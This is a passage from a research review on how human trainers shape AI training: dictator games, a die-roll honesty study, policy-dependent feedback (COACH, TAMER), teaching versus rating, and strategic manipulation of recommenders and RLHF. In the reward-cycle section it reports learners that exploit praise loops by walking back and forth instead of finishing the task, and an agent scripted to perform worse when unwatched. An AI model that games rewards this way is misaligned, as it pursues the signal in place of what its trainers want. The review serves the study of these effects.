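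Dictators' expectations of others may also have affected their choices. Before the algorithm decided, dictators whose payment depended on other people's data guessed what an algorithm trained on that data would choose in three games. For each additional selfish choice they predicted, their own share of selfish choices was about 9 percentage points higher. Klockmann and colleagues found this link only among dictators with substantial influence, and suggest that people with a 1% share needed no further excuse. But the link was also positive in that group, whose 29 people are too few to show that it was weaker. The link may also exist because selfish people assume that others are like them.

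### Why some trainers paid to make an AI fair for strangers

In the ultimatum game, people training an AI that only strangers would face gave up money to reject unfair offers. The dictators in the Frankfurt study behaved as before after learning that strangers would face their algorithm. These results come from different comparisons, so they don't necessarily conflict.

Treiman and colleagues compared people who were told about the training with people who were not. In the Frankfurt experiments, everyone was told about the training, and only the information about whom it would affect varied. In both sets of experiments, once people knew they were training an algorithm, it made little difference whom the training affected. Ultimatum players rejected unfair offers about equally often whether they were training for themselves or for others, and dictators who were sole trainers were about equally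 selfish whether the algorithm would decide for their own pair or for another.

The dictators might therefore already have been fairer than they would have been without any training, so the extra information could add little. Consistent with this, the sole trainers seemed to value the receiver's money even when the receiver had more than they did, which Klockmann and colleagues note is not what studies usually find. If knowing about the training made the sole trainers kinder, those who shared the work with 99 others may just have behaved as they normally would. Or the sole trainers may have behaved normally, and the others may have used their small share as an excuse to behave worse than usual. Deciding between these explanations would require comparing them with a group that played the same games without any algorithm.

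The games also differ in ways that could produce a real disagreement. Rejecting an unfair offer lets a trainer stand up for fairness and punish somebody at the same time, a satisfaction that a dictator doesn't get from giving money away. Rejecting an unfair offer also cost at most 15 cents, whereas generosity in the 18 games cost a dictator between €0.40 and €3.60.

Pivotality could also matter in the ultimatum game. Players who read that their responses would train an AI may have thought of themselves as its only trainer. If so, the Frankfurt results suggest that a message mentioning a hundred other trainers would have produced a smaller awareness effect.

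### Choosing the training data for a machine that reports die rolls

A trainer can also supply examples of a behaviour without performing it. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) studied people who chose examples for a machine to learn from. They used a standard test of honesty in which participants see a die roll, report the number, and earn one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, honest reports earned 35 cents and reporting a six every time earned 60.

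The researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four versions of the task. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other three had a machine report them, and each group instructed it in a different way.

| How the participant determined the reports | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported each roll in person | All ten reports matched the rolls | About 95% |
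| Wrote a rule for each possible roll | Every rule matched the roll | About 75% |
| Chose one of three datasets to train the machine | The dataset in which reports matched the rolls | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | The dial fully on accuracy | About 15% |

The reports always matched the rolls in one of the three datasets, were sometimes higher in another, and were always six in the third. About half the participants trained their machine on one of the two dishonest sets, though almost nobody in the first group lied when reporting in person. A second experiment with 801 people gave very similar rates, even though participants could decline to use the machine and about half did.

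Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by the discomfort of seeing oneself, or being seen, as dishonest. Someone reporting in person has to look at a three and enter a six. Someone writing rules does not have to lie at that moment but must still spell out that a three should become a six. Someone choosing a dataset does not have to spell out anything, because the machine works out what to do from the examples. The examples showed ten rolls but only five reports, which left some doubt about how the machine would behave, so a participant could hope for a higher payment without stating a lie.

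This account fits the order of the results, but it does not predict the drop from 95% to 75%. The rule-writers had to be completely explicit, and the researchers had not expected them to be less honest than people reporting in person. Having something else file the report may be enough to make lying easier. The number of decisions could also matter, since people who cheated when reporting in person had to lie repeatedly, while a rule-writer could decide once.

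The figure for the dial needs some caution because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. A participant who left it in the middle out of indecision counted as a partial cheat, and random settings would have produced about 14% honesty. This is less of a problem for the datasets. Choosing randomly among the three would have made 33% of people honest, and the range of uncertainty around the observed rate was entirely above that in both experiments.

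Vagueness seems to matter more than whether the helper is a machine. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, with no clear evidence that they asked machines more often than people (p = 0.12). Delegating to a person can also give people distance from a decision. In an earlier experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, people who could pick someone to play a dictator game for them tended to pick those who would give the least away. Delegating does not always make people more selfish, though. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports more cooperation among people who delegated to artificial agents in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

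Unlike the Frankfurt experiments, the die-roll study included people who did not train an AI. But it does not isolate the effect of knowing that one is training an AI, because the people who chose a dataset also did a different task from the others. The study does show that people can choose training examples that are less honest than their own behavior. A developer who took the chosen examples as evidence of how these people report die rolls would wrongly conclude that half of them cheat.

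The study also shows that responsibility does not guarantee honest training. Each participant alone decided what their machine would learn, as the sole trainers in Frankfurt did, yet half still chose dishonest data. The Frankfurt dictators created their data by making choices that paid a real person, whereas in the die-roll task the dishonest data already existed and only the experimenter lost money.

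### What this implies for one rater among thousands

A rater who supplies a thousandth of a dataset has even less influence than the dictators with a 1% share. The Frankfurt results give little reason to expect a further decline beyond that point, since people with half the data were already as selfish as those with a hundredth. A team of 20 raters might feel no more responsible than a team of 2,000. (A rater's actual influence depends on the training pipeline and can be much larger than their share of the data.)

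Dictators in the Frankfurt experiments could take money from someone else, but for most raters, being selfish would mean saving effort by skimming a long answer or leaving a doubtful claim unchecked. Weaker responsibility would then make ratings more careless, but not necessarily less ethical. The experiments could not show this, partly because the researchers made dictators wait several seconds before confirming each choice.

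The awareness effect might also be smaller in a large workforce. If people reject unfair offers partly because they feel an AI's character depends on them, a rater who knows that thousands of others are also training it has less reason to set an example. But people who enjoy expressing a principle may do so however little it changes the model, as people vote in elections that their own vote will not decide.

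A company could try to restore raters' feeling of responsibility by reminding them that millions of people will use the model. However, the researchers told the dictators something similar about future pairs, and it had no detectable effect. Raters might respond differently if the system could affect them personally. Someone who rates a system for screening job applications may one day apply for a job through it, without knowing whether it will favour people like them. The Frankfurt dictators became fairer in a comparable position, but they had a definite payment coming within days, and the vague prospect of meeting the system years later may influence raters much less.

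Raters also resemble the people who chose datasets, because they approve or reject text they did not write. A person who would never exaggerate to a customer might still prefer the more exaggerated of two sales messages. The die-roll study suggests that this is most likely when the trainer profits from the result. For example, a salesperson on commission would profit when choosing past conversations to train an assistant. An ordinary rater on a fixed wage does not have this temptation.

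Researchers could test the prediction about responsibility by randomly assigning raters to be told that they supply all, half or a tiny fraction of a model's training data, then counting how many planted errors each group misses. If raters behave like the Frankfurt dictators, those told they supply all the data will miss the fewest errors, and the other two groups will miss more, in roughly equal numbers.

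## Feedback given as teaching rather than as a rating

Trainers who are trying to teach an AI may give feedback that differs from their opinion of each act, even if they feel fully responsible for the AI and gain nothing from how it turns out. For example, a swimming teacher may cheer when a nervous beginner puts their face in the water and frown when an experienced swimmer does only that. Someone who recorded only the cheer and the frown could not work out what the teacher thinks of the act itself.

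A teacher gives feedback to change what the learner does next, rather than to rate how good an act is. A developer who treats this feedback as a set of ratings may therefore misread it, even if the teacher is honest and careful.

### How a learner's record changes the feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues designed their scripted virtual dog to test for this. They asked people to train the dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green ones, and told them that earlier training had left it "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. A bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. Each dog behaved in its usual way for two rounds. In the third round every dog took the detour, so all the participants judged the same first step on the scale from −50 to 50.

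| Dog's behaviour in the first two rounds | Mean feedback on the same step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to praise the step when it was taken by the dog that had been trampling the green tiles, and to punish it when it was taken by either of the other two dogs. MacGlashan and colleagues call this policy-dependent feedback, meaning that the feedback on an action depends on how well the learner has been behaving.

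Only the group with the bad dog differed reliably from the others, and the gap between −18.3 and −10.8 could be due to chance. People clearly disapproved of the alright dog, even though its behaviour had not changed. If they had judged purely by improvement, they should have been neutral towards it and hardest on the good dog, which had got worse. The alright dog's trainers may have lost patience, since they had already watched the same detour twice and nothing they did had any effect, or they may just have disliked detours. Feedback in this experiment seems to have reflected both the step itself and the dog's progress.

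Everyone in the experiment was training the dog, so the results show that trainers take a learner's record into account, but not that they do so because they are teaching. Someone with no interest in teaching might also judge a mediocre performance more kindly after two bad ones. To separate the two explanations, the experiment would need another group to judge the same three rounds after hearing that the dog could not learn.

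### The advantage function

Researchers in reinforcement learning already had a measure of how much an action improves on a learner's usual behaviour. It combines two quantities. Q(s, a) is the total reward the learner can expect if it takes action a in situation s and follows its current policy from then on. V(s) is the total it can expect if it follows its policy in s as well, so V(s) is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the policy chooses each action. The advantage function is the difference between them:

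A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that people's feedback on an action resembles its advantage, a number that is positive if the action is better than what the learner does on average and negative if it is worse.

If three possible actions have fixed values of 0, 5 and 10, a learner that almost always picks the worst one has an expected value V of about 0, so the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 0 = +5. Once the learner almost always picks the best action, V is about 10, and the middle action has an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5. A trainer whose feedback follows the advantage function will praise the middle action at first and punish it later, without changing their mind about its value.

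With more gradual progress, the feedback would look like this:

| Stage | How often the learner picks the actions worth 0, 5 and 10 | V | Feedback on the worst action | Feedback on the middle action | Feedback on the best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.5 | −1.5 | +3.5 | +8.5 |
| Midway | One third each | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Late | 10%, 10%, 80% | 8.5 | −8.5 | −3.5 | +1.5 |

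Praise for the best action shrinks as the learner adopts it, and would reach zero if the learner never did anything else, so the trainer doesn't have to keep praising it forever. Praising the middle action early on gives an unskilled learner something to aim for before it discovers the best one. Animal trainers use similar methods.

Reading the same numbers as fixed scores gives misleading results. Suppose the learner acts 100 times at each stage and a developer averages all the feedback on each action. The best action averages about +3 and the worst about −3, a gap of 6 when the true gap is 10. The gap shrinks because the worst action gets most of its feedback early, when the trainer expects little, and the best action gets most of its feedback late, when the trainer has got used to it.

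Comparisons between two outputs avoid this particular distortion. If a rater judges two answers to the same prompt by how far each one beats the model's usual standard, V lowers both judgements equally and drops out of the difference:

A(s, a₁) − A(s, a₂) = Q(s, a₁) − Q(s, a₂)

A rater comparing two answers will prefer the same one however much the model has improved. Scores that raters give one at a time over several months can shift, because raters who have come to expect more might give a 4 in autumn to an answer that got a 6 in spring. Raters can still use comparisons to teach in other ways. A rater who has just read ten long-winded answers might choose a short one to discourage the habit, even if the longer answer is slightly better.

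### Learning from feedback with TAMER and COACH

Assuming that people give fixed scores can cause problems for a learning algorithm. Knox and Stone (2008) proposed TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement), a method for training an agent that would ideally require no knowledge of how the agent learns.

The design of a TAMER agent assumes that the trainer has a settled opinion of each action in each situation. The agent treats each piece of feedback as a sample of that opinion, learns to predict the feedback for each action, and takes the action with the highest prediction, without considering feedback that would come later. Knox, Glass and colleagues explain in *How humans teach agents* (2012) that the agent does not need to add up later feedback because people already consider an action's long-term effects when they judge it.

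MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which rewarding a TAMER agent for a correct action made it stop taking that action. They wanted a wheeled robot to stay still whenever it saw a pink ball, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. They first used a burst of rapid rewards, which added up to a large number, to teach it to stay still, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. They rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward.

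To see what went wrong, suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot had learned to expect feedback of 8 for staying and 5 for driving forward. If it then receives a single reward of 1 for staying, it treats this as evidence that staying is worth much less than 8. If it moves its estimate halfway towards 1, the estimate falls to 4.5, and driving forward looks like the better choice. The same thing can happen whenever a trainer praises a familiar success less than before.

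MacGlashan and colleagues built a different algorithm around policy-dependent feedback and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. After each action, COACH changes the policy directly:

change in θ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Here θ is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy, α is the size of the learning step, and f is the person's feedback. The term π(s, a) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in situation s, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction to change θ to raise that probability. Dividing by the probability prevents common actions from being favored merely because they are chosen more often.

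Positive feedback therefore always makes an action more likely, even when the praise is faint, and giving no feedback changes nothing. This lets a trainer praise less and less without undoing earlier lessons. If the feedback matches the advantage function, the policy also moves towards a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve. However, trainers cannot see the learner's policy, so they have to estimate it by watching the learner.

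With COACH, the robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each. With TAMER, it learned the three simplest but failed at two that built on earlier lessons. For one of these, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then gave a large reward for the whole sequence. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who deliberately reduced praise as the robot improved. The test therefore shows that COACH can use such feedback, but not how often ordinary people would give it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues later combined COACH with a neural network in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019). The network learned tasks in Minecraft from screen images and 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

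A developer usually cannot know in advance what kind of feedback a trainer will give. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (Shah, Halpern and colleagues, 2021) considers three kinds: a reward for the immediate result of each action, a plain signal of whether the action was right, and the advantage function. The researchers found that COACH could settle on a poorer policy than necessary under all three, partly because it does not discount delayed rewards. They proved that a modified version converges with any of them. But the proof assumes a consistent trainer, and the people who trained the virtual dog did not follow any of these patterns exactly.

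### Praise as a message

Trainers may praise a learner because they expect it to want more praise, or because they expect it to understand that it has done the right thing. The psychologist Mark Ho, who worked with MacGlashan on the virtual dog (a different Ho worked with Treiman), devised a way to tell these expectations apart. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), by Ho, Littman and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people trained dogs on a grid of nine tiles. A dog started in the bottom left corner and had to walk two tiles up a path and two tiles right, into a house, while avoiding the other four tiles, which were a garden.

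People could give a dog treats (+1), praise (+0.5), nothing (0), a scolding (−0.5), a mild shock (−1), or anything in between. A teacher might praise every correct step, including a step out of the garden, scold every step into or through the garden, and give treats when the dog enters the house. A dog that walks straight home earns three praises and the treats, for a total of 2.5. It could instead walk three steps along the path, cut down through the garden and step back onto the tile where it started, earning four praises and two scoldings, for a total of +1. With ten steps, it can complete this loop once and still go home, for a total of 3.5, and if there is no limit, it can earn more by circling forever than by going home.

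A positive reward cycle is a series of actions that brings the learner back to where it began with more reward than punishment. A teacher who expected the learner to seek rewards would avoid creating one. The cycle does no harm if the learner takes praise only as a sign that a step was correct.

In the first experiment, 39 people judged 24 isolated steps, each by a different dog. Their feedback on the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average. Ho, Cushman and colleagues analysed the same data further and added several experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (2019). They had also asked the 39 people what a dog would like, and 35 thought it would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing at all. Judging by each person's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that a dog would enjoy repeating. Some people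 made this especially easy by praising a dog anywhere on the path, even when it was walking away from the house.

It made no difference whether the rewards and punishments seemed physical or verbal. In a follow-up with 80 people, half used a scale that ran from a shock to a biscuit, with a tap and a rub in between, and the other half could only scold or praise. Positive reward cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 of the 40 people in the first group and 35 of the 40 in the second.

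To test whether people stop creating these cycles once a dog knows the route, Ho and colleagues had 37 people train a single dog over eight simulated days. The researchers scripted its progress, made it perform perfectly on the sixth and seventh days, and sent it round the loop on the eighth. The loop still earned +0.67 on average. In a longer version, 41 people saw seven perfect days in a row before the loop, and the loop's total was no longer clearly above zero. Praise for the correct steps had fallen by then, but it was still worth about 0.4. The advantage function predicts this decline, but under it praise should have disappeared altogether once the dog stopped making mistakes.

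In the last three experiments, each with 180 people, the learner actually responded to the feedback. Some people trained an algorithm that maximised its total reward, while others trained one designed to infer which behaviour the teacher wanted. Both kinds learned to stay on the path. The inferring algorithms generally went on to learn the whole route, but the reward-maximisers often walked back and forth collecting praise and never entered the house. Algorithms that were better at maximising reward tended to learn the task less well.

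The participants could watch this happening, and they believed that their bonus depended on how well the learner later performed alone. Yet people training reward-maximisers did not cut back their praise more than the others did, although doing so could have solved the problem. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded only entering the house and punished wrong turns succeeded with every algorithm. The results were much the same when the learner was a virtual four-year-old boy instead of a dog.

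Ho and colleagues conclude that people use rewards and punishments mainly to communicate. In *Social is special* (2017), Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues had already argued that learners do better when they treat feedback as communication. In their example, a mentor praises a student for writing short, clear sentences. A student who wrote that way only to earn praise would stop after graduating, while one who took the praise as information about good writing would continue. In *Punishment* (2020), Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expected a punishment that conveyed disapproval but caused the offender no loss to work as well as one that caused a loss.

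Someone who simply marked each step right or wrong, with no thought of a learner, would also create a positive reward cycle, so the cycle is not evidence that teaching changed anyone's feedback. Everyone in these experiments was teaching, so the experiments cannot show how the same people would have rated the steps if they had not been teaching. They do show that a learner can go badly wrong by adding up judgements that people meant to apply only to single steps, and that risk would remain even if knowing that one is training an AI had no effect on feedback.

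### Showing a task and merely doing it

*Showing versus Doing* (2016) directly compares demonstrations by people who are teaching with demonstrations by people who are not. Ho, Littman and colleagues gave 59 people a grid with three possible goals and told them which one held the reward. One group earned a bonus by reaching it. The other earned a bonus if a partner, who would see their moves but did not know the goal, could use those moves to find the reward.

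People who were showing the goal chose more revealing routes. If the goal was in the top right corner, for instance, they tended to go up and then right, because someone who went right first might have been heading for the goal in the bottom right corner. For each of the two goals where the choice of route mattered in this way, they took the more revealing route on an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for people who were just doing the task.

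The researchers had predicted this with a model in which the demonstrator imagines what an observer will conclude:

P(show route j when the goal is R) ∝ P(observer infers R from j)^α

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and α measures how strongly the demonstrator favours informative routes. Suppose that people who want goal A take route 1 or route 2 equally often, and that people who want goal B take route 1 or route 3 equally often. If an observer sees someone set off on route 1, the probability that they want A is 0.5. If the observer sees them set off on route 2, the probability is 1, because only people who want A take that route. A demonstrator trying to show that the goal is A will therefore take route 2 twice as often as route 1 if α is 1, and four times as often if α is 2. Someone who is only trying to reach A has no reason to favour either route.

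Demonstrators had more to explain in the second experiment, where each of three tile colours could be safe or make them lose points. The 58 participants knew which colours were safe when they crossed the grid. Those who were just doing the task took efficient routes. Those who were showing it to someone else wandered over the safe colours and doubled back. They made an average of 1.38 return visits to tiles, compared with 0.10 for the other group. A detour across the orange tiles shows an observer that orange is safe, which the observer could not tell from an efficient route that happened to miss those tiles.

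Such detours can help or harm a trained model, depending on how it learns. Ho and colleagues gave both sets of walks to an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm, which infers the rewards that would explain people's behaviour. The algorithm recovered the true rewards more accurately from the people who were showing, although it was not designed with teachers in mind. However, the researchers had allowed only the goal tile to have a positive value. Without that restriction, the algorithm might have inferred that people walked over orange tiles because they liked them. Behavioural cloning, which copies actions without inferring their purpose, would reproduce the detours.

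These two experiments compare teaching with ordinary performance, but the learner was another person. People may demonstrate differently for a machine, especially if they do not expect it to recognise a hint. The bonus for the partner's success also gave demonstrators an incentive to be clear, which a typical paid demonstrator might not have.

### Teaching compared with critiquing

Knox and colleagues tested whether people give different feedback when they believe they are teaching. Students at the University of Texas at Austin watched an agent play Tetris and pressed one key when it placed a piece well and another when it placed one badly. The researchers randomly assigned 27 students to be told that the agent was learning from them, and 30 to be told that they were critiquing a recording. They trained TAMER agents on the feedback from both groups.

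The two groups of teachers gave feedback about equally often, and their agents cleared similar numbers of rows. Most of the researchers had expected teachers to give less feedback once the agent played reasonably well, which would leave it with less to learn from. Others had expected teachers to pay more attention and train better agents.

A study can fail to find a difference simply because it was too small, so Knox and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were 4.67 times as likely under "no difference" as under a standard range of possible differences for the frequency of feedback, and 4.28 times as likely for the agents' performance. Knox and colleagues concluded that developers do not need to trick trainers into thinking that nothing is learning from them.

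This is moderate evidence against a large awareness effect in this task. The two groups may still have judged the same placements differently, because the researchers compared how often people gave feedback, not whether it was positive or negative. Teachers could have praised a clumsy placement that critics marked down, and the agents might still have learned equally well. The critics also knew the recording showed an agent learning, so they may have made allowances for it as a teacher would.

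In any case, the instructions left little room for teaching strategies, because they asked students to rate the agent's moves by pressing one key for a good move and the other for a bad one. Both groups responded so often that Knox and colleagues asked people in the next experiment to reward or punish the agent only if they felt it was necessary, and the students then gave less feedback.

The students in that second experiment were all teaching an agent. In one group, the agent deliberately made worse moves when its trainer's attention dropped. Overall, this did not clearly increase feedback, and these agents ended up playing worse than agents that always made the best move they knew. Among students who trained their agents well, there was weak evidence (p < 0.1) that bad behaviour led to more feedback.

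In an earlier study, Thomaz and Breazeal had people teach a software agent with rewards and punishments. People gave more reward than punishment, and seemed to use rewards to guide the agent as well as to judge it. A trainer might, for example, reward a robot for turning towards a cup in the hope that it would pick the cup up. The critics in the Tetris experiment also gave more reward than punishment, even though they thought nobody was learning from them, so a teacher's wish to encourage may not fully explain the extra reward.

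The Tetris players and the people who demonstrated routes may have behaved differently because they had different amounts of freedom. A demonstrator could add a detour or go back over a tile, while a Tetris player could only approve or disapprove of each placement and was told when to do so. If freedom explains the difference, a rater who follows a detailed scoring guide should behave much like a Tetris player, and believing that a model is learning should have more effect on people who write example answers for it. The demonstrators' bonus for informing a partner could also explain the difference, since the Tetris players had no equivalent.

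## Answers chosen to steer the model

Some trainers try to teach the model to do its task better, which is usually what the developer wants too. Others have their own idea of what the model should become. Someone who dislikes bullet points might always choose the answer without them, even when the other answer is better, hoping that the next model will use fewer. This is strategic feedback, which people choose for its effect on the future model rather than to report their view.

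Selfish attempts to steer the model explained little of people's behavior in the bargaining experiments. They seem more likely on music and video services, where users' clicks affect what is later recommended to them.

### Enjoying a video now or getting better ones later

A naive user considers only the immediate payoff. Cen and colleagues define a strategic user as one whose way of responding maximises the expected total payoff from all the recommendations:

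U(Z_1, B_1) + … + U(Z_T, B_T)

Z_t is the item the platform recommends at step t, B_t is what the user does with it, U is the user's payoff, and T is the number of recommendations. Later items depend on what the user did earlier, so a strategic user needs some belief, right or wrong, about how the algorithm works.

Suppose a platform recommends a cat video worth 5 points to a user if they watch it and 0 if they skip it. The user believes that watching will bring three more cat videos worth 2 points each, and that skipping will bring three varied videos worth 4 each. Watching then gives a total of 5 + 6 = 11, and skipping gives 0 + 12 = 12. A naive user, who considers only the current video, watches it, but a strategic user skips it, and the platform records a lack of interest in something the user would have enjoyed.

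The same strategic user would watch the video if it were the last one. They would also watch it, but not like it, if they believed that the algorithm counted only likes. A naive user would behave the same way in all these cases. Cen and colleagues therefore looked for strategic users by varying what people believed about the algorithm and whether they expected recommendations from it.

### The music-player experiment

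The researchers recruited 750 people online and analysed data from 657, after excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved very unusually. In two five-minute sessions, participants used a music player built for the study and could like, dislike or skip each song.

At the start, the researchers told half the participants that they were testing an algorithm that would learn their taste and recommend songs at the end. They told the other half that they wanted to learn what music people in general like. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song. They told a third group nothing about how the algorithm worked and instructed them to behave as they would on Spotify or Pandora.

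People told that likes and dislikes counted used them on an average of 11.7 songs, while those told that listening time counted used them on 6.4. The ratio is about 1.8, although the paper's summary gives it as 1.9.

| Comparison | Likes and dislikes | Skips within five seconds | Other clicks, such as pause and back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expecting recommendations, compared with not expecting them | +3.6 (p < 0.001) | +3.0 (p = 0.009) | +6.9 (p = 0.04) |
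| Told that likes count, compared with told nothing | +2.9 (p < 0.001) | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Told that listening time counts, compared with told nothing | −3.0 (p < 0.001) | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The drop in the last row suggests that people already had beliefs about how such algorithms work. The group that was told nothing probably assumed, from using other music services, that likes mattered.

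Someone who presses "like" on six songs they enjoy instead of three is still being honest, so an increase in ratings does not necessarily mean that people are giving false ones. The experiment shows that behaviour depends on what people believe about the algorithm, which contradicts the exogeneity assumption, but it does not show how many people misrepresented their taste. At least one participant did, reporting in a survey at the end that they hated a Blink-182 song but pressed "like" anyway because "I love Blink and I love punk music".

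Honest clicks can also mislead a platform that doesn't know why people are making them. Cen and colleagues point out that if likes rise when a company tries out a new algorithm, users may be enjoying the new recommendations less and clicking more to push the algorithm in another direction. The company could then wrongly conclude that people prefer the new recommendations.

### Whether participants were only being helpful

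A demand effect could easily explain why people pressed "like" more often after a researcher told them that likes counted. Cen and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that demand effects cannot explain all their results.

The researchers point out that the promise of recommendations changed every behaviour they measured, even though each participant saw only one description of the study and could not easily guess the comparison. But people can try to be helpful without knowing the comparison. A participant who reads that an algorithm will learn from their interactions may conclude that the researchers want many interactions. This could also explain why participants clicked pause and back more often, though no instruction had mentioned those buttons and pausing a song seems unlikely to improve someone's recommendations.

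The researchers also cite changes in behaviour that the description of the algorithm did not mention. People who were told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes. This is harder to explain as obedience, although they may have concluded that the researchers no longer cared about likes. The second example is a change in how much listening times varied among people who were told about likes, but the evidence for it was weak (p = 0.06).

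Their last argument is that younger people responded to the promise of recommendations mainly by skipping more songs, while older people made more use of the other controls. They say a demand effect should not depend on age, but it could if younger and older people have different ideas about how to be helpful.

Comparing frequent and infrequent users of music services gives better evidence. The promise of recommendations added 4.7 likes and dislikes among people who used such services more than once a week, and 1.5 among the rest (p = 0.03 for the difference). Frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations and no obvious reason to be more obliging, though they may also be more used to pressing the buttons.

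One result does not fit the strategic account well. If people adapted to what the algorithm counts in order to get better recommendations, its description should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations than on those who did not. The researchers found no strong evidence of this. They suggest that most participants believed likes were the best way to influence an algorithm, and so used them more when recommendations were at stake, regardless of the description. That doesn't explain why people with nothing to gain responded to the description at all. They may have been following habits from other services or trying to help the researchers. The gap between 11.7 and 6.4 is therefore weaker evidence of steering than the smaller effect of promising recommendations.

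It is also uncertain how common steering is in daily life. The survey asked participants whether they ever "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them, and gave examples that may have prompted some people to say yes. Cen and colleagues used ChatGPT to classify the answers and counted about 47% of participants as definitely steering. In an earlier draft, they had classified the answers by hand and counted only about 20%, with another 38% unclear. Some participants described considerable effort, such as keeping several YouTube accounts or playing music they disliked to confuse the algorithm.

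### Exaggeration, averages and medians

Listeners mostly steer their own recommendations, but people who rate a chatbot shape a model they share with others who want something else, which gives the raters a reason to exaggerate.

Suppose five raters score an answer from 0 to 10, and each wants the mean to be as close as possible to their honest score. Their honest scores are 2, 3, 4, 4 and 7, so the mean is 4.0. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 7, the mean rises to 4.6, which is closer to 7.

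The median, the middle score when the five are in order, stays at 4. The last rater cannot raise it by reporting a higher number, and would lower it by reporting anything below 4. The rater whose true score is 2 cannot lower it by reporting 0. In this case the median is what economists call strategyproof, which means that nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences.

If the developer uses the mean, the other raters can exaggerate too. The reported scores might end up as 0, 0, 5, 5 and 10, which again gives a mean of 4.0, and no rater can move it closer to the score they want. But the individual scores are badly misleading, because they suggest that two raters found the answer worthless and one thought it perfect.

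A drawback of the median is that it ignores how strongly people feel. If the first rater had honestly rated the answer 0 because they noticed a dangerous error, the mean would fall to 3.6 but the median would still be 4.

Raters who compare answers can't exaggerate a preference by giving a score of 10, but a rater who slightly prefers one style can make that preference look strong under the Bradley–Terry formula by choosing that style every time.

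Raters can also lie about which answer they prefer. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that RLHF can behave like a Borda count when the reward model lacks information about why raters disagree. In a Borda count, an option gets one point each time a voter ranks it above another option. Suppose three raters rank three answers in the order A, B, C, and two rank them B, A, C. Answer A gets 8 points, B gets 7 and C gets none. If the two raters who prefer B each lie about just one comparison, saying that C is better than A, then A drops to 6 points and B wins with 7.

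### How one rater can change the result

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what raters could gain by misreporting their preferences. They describe each answer by a list of features and assume that a rater scores it by multiplying each feature by a personal weight and adding the results. The rater wants the final policy to score well by their true weights, but can choose between answers as if they had different ones.

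The researchers show that two existing methods for combining the preferences of raters who disagree are not strategyproof. One method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, looks for the policy with the highest average score across raters, with a cautious allowance for uncertainty. In their example, a model can give one of two answers, which differ in two features. If those features are brevity and warmth, answer A has 0.5 of each, and answer B has 0.75 of brevity and no warmth. The first rater cares only about brevity and the second only about warmth.

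| | Score for answer A | Score for answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First rater, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Second rater, honest | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| First rater, pretending to dislike warmth | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first rater pretends | 0.5 | 0.75 |

If both raters are honest, the method chooses answer A. If the first rater pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like brevity, it chooses B. The lie raises the first rater's true score from 0.5 to 0.75 and lowers the second rater's from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie works against the other method, MaxMin-RLHF, which is designed to maximize the score of the least satisfied rater.

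One dishonest rater can do much more damage in the worst case. Suppose 99 raters would each gain 1 point from answer A, and one rater would gain 0.1 points from answer B. B also strongly displays a feature that nobody cares about, such as a particular layout. If the last rater pretends to care about the layout so much that B appears to be worth 100 points to them, B beats A by 100 to 99. The other raters lose 99 points in total, and the dishonest rater gains 0.1. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the group's loss can be almost as large as their mathematical model allows.

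This case depends on the other raters having weak preferences. The model limits how strong a preference anyone can report, and one rater can outweigh 99 others only if the others' honest preferences add up to no more than that limit. The proof also assumes unlimited data from every rater. Standard RLHF trains one reward model on everyone's comparisons together, so a single rater probably can't exaggerate as much.

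The rater in the first example also had to know what the other rater wanted, which answers were available and how the method would combine their preferences. Few paid raters know any of this, and many may not care which style the model adopts. The paper contains no data from people, so it shows what raters could gain by lying but not how often they do it.

### What a strategyproof method costs

A method that nobody can manipulate may produce much worse results. Kleine Buening and colleagues show this with the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a 1970s result about voting. If an election can have three or more outcomes and does not involve chance, the only rule that nobody can manipulate is to let one fixed voter decide. Allowing chance adds little, since the rule can then only pick at random either one voter to decide alone or a vote between two fixed options.

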